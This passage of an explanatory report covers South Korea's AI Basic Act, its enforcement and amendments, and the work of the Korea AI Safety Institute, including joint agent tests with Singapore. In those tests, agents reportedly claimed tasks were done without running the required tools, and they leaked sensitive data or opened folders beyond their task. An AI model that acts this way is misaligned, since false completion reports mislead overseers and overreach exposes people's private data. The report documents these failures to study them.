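The act's duties have applied since January, but the ministry has suspended most enforcement, including investigations and fines. It makes exceptions for serious harm to society, such as deaths or human rights violations. The pause on investigations probably matters more than the pause on fines. A $20,000 fine means little to a large company, but without investigations the ministry has to rely mainly on what companies choose to tell it.

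The ministry set a minimum length for the pause on fines but no end date. On 29 October 2026, 박 of the Busan Ilbo reported that the period was still "at least one year", so fines could start on 22 January 2027 at the earliest.

The ministry may not be ready by then. In March it published for comment a draft notice on the duties of high-impact operators, and in July another on the safety of large models, but it had finalised neither by late October. Companies have therefore spent nine months under two sets of duties without final instructions on how to meet them. If that is still true in January, the case for extending the pause on those duties will be strong. The case for extending it for advance notice would be weaker, because notice is simple to give and the ministry has already explained it in its guidelines.

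### What companies ask about

By September 2026 the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system counted as high-impact (조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). The desk operates through the software industry's association, whose AI policy committee Bae chaired in 2025. This arrangement may make companies more willing to ask, but it also means an industry body helps explain the rules to its own members.

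The labelling rule shows why they are confused. A company may mark AI output visibly or invisibly, for example with data that only a machine can read. But under the guidelines, a company that uses an invisible mark must also tell people at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output, which removes much of the invisible mark's appeal.

Companies also disagree about who should do the labelling. One legal expert told 조 that the model's developer should do it, since the developer has the technical means to build in an invisible mark. CCIA (2025), a trade group for large technology companies, wanted the transparency duties to fall on deployers. Ahn Cheol-soo, an opposition lawmaker, has proposed a compromise in which developers would add the machine-readable mark and deployers would add the visible one.

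### Changes to the law

The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect. The last of those amendments, which mostly promote the use of AI, came into force on 21 July 2026. Public bodies must now consider AI products first when they buy, and the ministry has a new procedure for confirming which products qualify. The state must also support people who have trouble using AI. The ministry's draft rules added job seekers, farmers and women returning to work to that group, as Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains. Job seekers will not necessarily be told when an employer uses AI on them.

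Stricter proposals are still in the Assembly. Lawmakers introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August alone, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The main ones would:

- let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety (Kim Sung-won, People Power Party)
- make companies set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems (Kim Hyun, Democratic Party)
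- count AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact (Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party)
- exempt minor edits such as colour correction from labelling (Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party)

A compute threshold is easy to apply, but it misses smaller models that are unusually good at tasks such as hacking. The first bill would fix this by letting the state designate such models whatever their size. Developers would have less certainty, because they can estimate their compute in advance but cannot predict how an official will judge risk.

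On 6 November the National AI Strategy Council decided that ministries should amend the Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones. Defence and national security are exceptions because the Act does not cover them, and the council also left open the possibility of a separate law on data centres. Kim of ZDNet Korea reported that the council made the decision because lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's entire four-year term.

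The council wants to clarify companies' existing duties and add few new ones. It would support fast legislation if AI misuse were endangering lives or basic rights and existing law were inadequate. This is close to Bae's own approach. The rule guides ministries but does not stop lawmakers from introducing any bill they choose.

### Too broad for business

The Federation of Korean Industries sent the ministry 19 requests in October. Its first concern was AI that companies build for their own staff. The Act does not make clear whether companies have the same duties for this AI as for a commercial service. This is even less clear when companies in one group share a system, because each is a separate legal entity. The federation wants such systems treated as internal unless they are high-impact.

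It also argued that the Act's definition of generative AI is too broad. The definition covers systems that produce output by imitating the structure and characteristics of their input data, which might include software that only predicts a score or recommends a product. Drug companies have a similar problem, because the guidelines exempt AI used as a research tool but do not make clear whether that includes systems that search for new drugs or predict their toxicity.

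These complaints about unclear rules are fair, and clarifying the rules would not make anyone less safe. The request to end public disclosure is more doubtful. The federation says trade secrets leave little to publish, and wants developers to give the information to deployers instead. Deployers do need it, but without publication, a rejected applicant or a journalist would have no easy way to see what safeguards a company claims to have.

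Business groups also disagree about timing. The federation asked the ministry to finalise the two missing notices quickly. BSA, which represents international software companies, had asked the ministry in August to delay the safety notice until the government finished revising the Act.

The ministry has responded to most of this by publishing guidelines, promising money for certification and impact assessments, and offering consulting on the duties. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, thinks guidance is not enough to settle the central question of what counts as a "significant impact". Seon told 조 that the definition should be in a binding law or decree so that companies can predict how it will apply to them.

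### Too weak for people harmed by AI

Activist groups helped push Korea towards an EU-style law, according to Park. Critics who want more protection mainly object that people may never learn that AI was used to judge them, and that the Act does little to help them if the judgment was wrong.

At the November seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, said the Act does not deal adequately with compensation or with how developers and the companies running their systems should share the blame. AI agents make this harder because they can take many steps quickly and leave no clear sign of which one went wrong. Jeong wants companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident, and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. He also warned against adding rules before assessing their costs and benefits.

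The two groups of critics conflict less than they seem to, because the federation's request on internal AI leaves out high-impact systems, the ones that worry Kang. The ministry could satisfy both by making the duties depend on whether a system seriously affects someone outside the company, regardless of who operates it. This would exempt routine office tools but still cover a bank's loan screening. Park reports that the council's action plan already calls for amendments to fix the Act's structural flaws, which gives the ministry an opportunity to make this change.

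Yoon Hye-sun, also a law professor at Hanyang, would go further. At a 25 November meeting on science and AI strategy that Bae attended, she proposed licences for AI researchers and developers, along with liability insurance, to deal with AI that makes its own decisions and acts on them (안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 써본 배경훈 "美 AI 서비스와 경쟁할 수 있겠다*).

Insurance is the more promising idea. It could pay victims without waiting for a long dispute over fault, and insurers would have a reason to charge careless companies more. But insurers would struggle to set prices at first because there is little history of such accidents. Licences could keep some reckless people out, but they would be hard to apply to open-weight models and would hold back small start-ups more than LG.

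Bae's reported remarks to journalists that day covered AI for All, chip supplies and cheating in exams, but not Yoon's proposals. Nine days earlier, ZDNet Korea had reported in a headline that the government planned to change the Act to support innovation by companies.

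## What does the Korea AI Safety Institute do under his ministry?

The Korea AI Safety Institute is the closest thing South Korea has to an AI inspector. It tests models for dangerous behaviour but cannot license them or stop their release. It opened on 27 November 2024, a month before the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, so Bae inherited it too.

### Who is responsible for it

The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body under the ministry. Its legal basis is Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, under which the science minister "may" operate such an institute but is not required to. Its tasks include analysing risks, researching policy and test methods, working with foreign counterparts and supporting the Act's safety duties for the largest models.

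The institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, told ZDNet Korea on 19 November 2026 that it evaluates risks and provides evidence, while companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict its features. The ministry can punish a company that breaks the Act, but a bad test result is not in itself a breach.

The ministry also controls much of what the institute can do. It draws up the safety budget, signs some of the agreements with foreign AI companies that the institute then carries out, and runs the foundation model contest whose entries the institute tests. The institute is in an awkward position because its parent ministry wants Korean models to succeed, and some of the institute's results could make those models look bad.

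### What it has tested

Between January 2025 and April 2026 the institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models. In May 2026 it published their names and the kinds of test it had run, but no scores. ZDNet Korea reported in June that this caution was a major reason some people questioned what the institute was achieving. Industry observers thought the institute was reluctant to reveal how far Korean models, including those in the contest, differed from the big global ones. They offered no proof, but outsiders can't rule out that explanation without the scores.

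The main exception was Kakao's model Kanana, which the institute tested with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body. The two presented the test as the country's first AI safety evaluation.

Kim also said the institute had helped the National Assembly evaluate AI before using it. An adviser without legal powers can be particularly useful to a buyer, who can reject a system that does badly much more easily than a company can reject its own model after spending heavily on it.

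At its offices in Seongnam, near Seoul, the institute tests AI models for offensive or false answers. Staff also examine whether new models have abilities that could threaten cybersecurity or national security, and how AI agents behave when they act on their own, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*.

Agents are harder to test than chatbots because a list of questions shows what a model would say, but not what it would do with access to files and software. Kim wants testers to watch an agent complete whole tasks in a simulated environment. In a cybersecurity test, for example, the agent would have to find a weakness, get into the system and reach a target, instead of solving separate puzzles. Such tests take longer and need many repeat runs, so they use more computing power and cost more.

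In June Kim promised to publish as much of future evaluations as possible unless the company objected, and said that some models might stay anonymous. That is an improvement, but the company with the worst result has the most reason to object. The ministry could solve this for the contest models by lending GPUs only to companies that agree to publication.

### The agent tests with Singapore

The institute's most detailed public results come from a joint project with its Singaporean counterpart. The two institutes tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work, when nobody is trying to trick them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) described the exercise in January, and a fuller report followed in June.

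The June report, by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes (2026), covers three agents and 12 tasks in areas such as customer support, software operations and office work. Each institute built its own test environment for the same scenarios, and language models graded the results against a separate set of criteria for each task. The report covers five kinds of risk. The examples below are illustrations and do not come from the report:

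| What the agent lacks | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Data awareness | It treats a salary as ordinary information |
| Audience awareness | It sends internal notes to a customer |
| Policy compliance | It ignores a rule to remove phone numbers |
| Data minimisation | It copies a whole personnel file to answer a question about one date |
| Access-boundary awareness | It opens a folder that is off limits for the task |

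None of the three agents handled every scenario both correctly and safely. Agents often finished the job but mishandled data, for example by looking up information they did not need. Some also said they had completed a task when they had not run the tool it required.

The January results covered 11 scenarios and the first three risks in the table. Each institute ran every scenario ten times with each model, for 660 runs in all. In Singapore's runs, the best model was fully correct and fully safe only 40% of the time, and the weakest never was, according to TinyFish's *Agents that complete the task can still leak*. Agents leaked data even when their instructions contained explicit rules for handling it.

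A dozen tasks are too few to estimate how often agents leak data in real offices, and automated graders can disagree with human ones. But the main finding, that an agent can do its job well and still be unsafe, does not depend on exact percentages. The report is less useful to a company choosing an agent because it identifies the models only as A, B and C.

### Why results differ between Korean and English

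Kim said the same model can get different safety results in English and Korean tests, so a good score abroad does not prove it is safe in Korea.

One likely reason is that developers have far more English text than Korean to train models on, and probably more English examples of requests that a model should refuse. A model may recognise a dangerous request in English but miss the same request in Korean. Filters for harmful wording can have the same weakness. Some dangers are also specific to Korea. For example, a model has to be able to recognise a Korean resident registration number to avoid revealing one.

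Participants from 14 countries found a similar problem in a 2026 exercise in Singapore. They tested AI applications for data leaks in English and regional languages, and found inconsistent security and inadequate multilingual protection, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The finding applies to the region's languages generally, not to Korean in particular.

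The test itself can also cause a difference, because a clumsy translation may hide what makes a request dangerous, and an automated grader may be less accurate in Korean than in English. The institute therefore needs tests that Koreans have written and checked, as well as translations of foreign ones. This is the strongest argument for having a Korean institute, since its British and American counterparts have little reason to do this work.

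Kim does not want companies to repeat the same tests in every country, though. The institute is trying to align its methods with other countries' so that they will accept Korean results. It also makes foreign research available in Korean. In March 2026 it published an official translation of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, with Korean examples added (Korea AISI, *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개*, 2026).

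### What its director says is missing

Kim said companies do not let the institute test their models just because it wants to. He wants the government to secure access to models before release through diplomacy and formal rules. Otherwise, the institute may have to wait until a model is public, when a warning is less useful. Developers cannot recall open-weight models, so a warning about one may come too late.

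The institute has asked the government for a site, cut off from outside networks, with hardware and tools that Korean companies could use to test their models. If an agent did something harmful during a test, the damage could not spread to other systems. Small companies would probably benefit most, since they are the least able to build such a site themselves.

Like Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service, Kim wants companies to keep logs of the instructions an AI system received and the actions it took. If an agent deleted a company's customer records, the log would help show whether the user gave a bad instruction or the agent misunderstood a good one. Kim also wants reporting and cooperation procedures that would let Korea get information about accidents abroad that harm people in Korea.

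The ministry's draft rules already include incident reports for models above the Act's compute threshold, but most of the gap remains. In June, no model was yet subject to the duties tied to that threshold, according to *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (박, 2026).

Yoon Hye-sun's proposals on 25 November would help with part of this. Besides licences for developers, she suggested giving autonomous AI systems identifiers, like car number plates, ETNews reported. Investigators could use an identifier to tell which system was involved, but they would still need its log to find out what went wrong.

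Access is the hardest of the three requests to meet for foreign models and the easiest for Korean ones. The institute has already tested the contest models, and the ministry could require any team that uses its GPUs to grant access before release. The ministry has much less leverage over an American company, which could delay its Korean launch or skip Korea.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to

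The ministry has tried to get cooperation through voluntary agreements instead. It signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026, covering safety frameworks and test methods, and two more in June.

On 17 June the institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI. The two will share knowledge of evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields, and exchange technical information for tests that reflect the Korean language and society. They also plan joint evaluations using the institute's Korean test data. It was OpenAI's fourth agreement with a national AI safety institute, after those of the United States, Britain and Japan. Park expected the agreement to help Korea check how much computation OpenAI uses in training. The ministry needs that figure to apply the Act's threshold and cannot easily get it without the developer's help.

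The ministry signed the Anthropic agreement a day later. It covers safety and cybersecurity, including quickly sharing information about threats and weaknesses in particular industries. The institute and Anthropic are to evaluate models and agents together, including testing for misuse in Korean and red-teaming autonomous agents. ETNews reported that the agreement grew out of a February meeting between Bae and Dario Amodei at the AI summit in India.

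As reported, neither agreement promises access to models before release. They may still lead to it, since a company that already works with the institute can more easily share an early version. But five months after both were signed, Kim still called access a problem to solve.

### The safety budget

On 6 October 2026 Lee Ju-hee, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, published a comparison of what the ministry planned to spend on making AI more powerful and on making it safer. She used the ministry's own data. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reported these figures for the 2027 proposal:

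| | Performance and infrastructure | Safety and trust |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Model development, computing, data | Safety evaluation, red-teaming, action on deepfakes, ethics and impact assessments |
| Amount | 6.149 trillion won | 27.4 billion won |
| Share of the 9.43 trillion won total | 65.2% | 0.3% |
| Increase on 2026 | 116% | 36% |

The ratio is 224 to 1, up from 36 to 1 in 2024, the first year with any money in the safety category. The growth rates imply a ratio of about 141 to 1 in 2026, so the gap widened sharply under Bae even though safety spending rose.

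The ratio does not show whether safety is underfunded, because the two kinds of work have very different costs. One project to buy GPU servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won, and without it the ratio would be about 84 to 1. A safety team needs skilled people and some computing power, but its budget does not need to match the ministry's spending on chips. The categories also leave out about a third of the total, and some spending on infrastructure may improve security.

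Kim's requests suggest that some useful safety work is going undone for lack of money. The institute wants a test facility it lacks, and its agent tests are getting more expensive. The safety budget also has to cover work on deepfakes and ethics. One percent of the GPU project's budget would be 38.5 billion won, more than the entire safety budget, so the ministry could double safety spending with little effect on its plans for AI development.

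More money could pay for the test facility, but it would not force a foreign company to hand over a model or a log. The institute also might not be able to spend a sudden increase well, because few people have the right skills. Kim says that testing whether a model helps make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from testing whether it is addictive for teenagers. He wants private specialists to do much of this work while the institute helps them reach an international standard.

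Lee's figures describe the government's proposal, not the final budget. The National Assembly could cut the proposed safety budget, but South Korea's constitution barred it from increasing that budget without the government's consent.

### The master plan and Bae's part in it

On 30 September, a week before Lee published her figures, the ministry announced a working group for a national AI safety master plan (국가 AI 안전 생태계 조성 마스터플랜, a provisional title). The plan is due by the end of December 2026. Lee Jin-su, the ministry's AI policy director, said it was time to strengthen the country's ability to respond to the risks of advanced AI (김 (2026), in *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표*).

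The draft has three strategies: a national system for managing AI safety, a stronger response to risks from the most advanced models, and safer AI in daily life. The working group was to review these from October and suggest additions. Its roughly 25 members are technical and legal experts and representatives of the ministry, the National AI Strategy Council, the safety institute, three other public bodies, Korean and foreign AI companies, and industry associations. The ministry's announcement did not mention consumer or civic groups. That is a weakness because companies know more about what safeguards cost them than about the harm people suffer without them, and the plan is partly about daily life.

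The ministry and the institute have begun collecting some of that information in other ways. On 12 November they launched a group of 80 volunteers who report AI errors and dangers. The institute checks the reports, uses them in its research and passes them to the companies concerned. In early 2027 at the earliest, it also plans to open a website where anyone can report a problem and get information or a referral to the right agency.

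Bae has contributed most directly to the institute's work by meeting with Amodei. In his September post on "speed responsibility", he called for brakes that work (박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*), but the institute was not among the five programmes he promised to continue. Kim proposes more specifically that someone should check before a release whether safety measures have kept up with the speed of development, and use the results to decide whether the model can be released or needs limits. For Bae's brakes to work like that, the master plan would have to give the institute access before release and specify who must act when a model fails.
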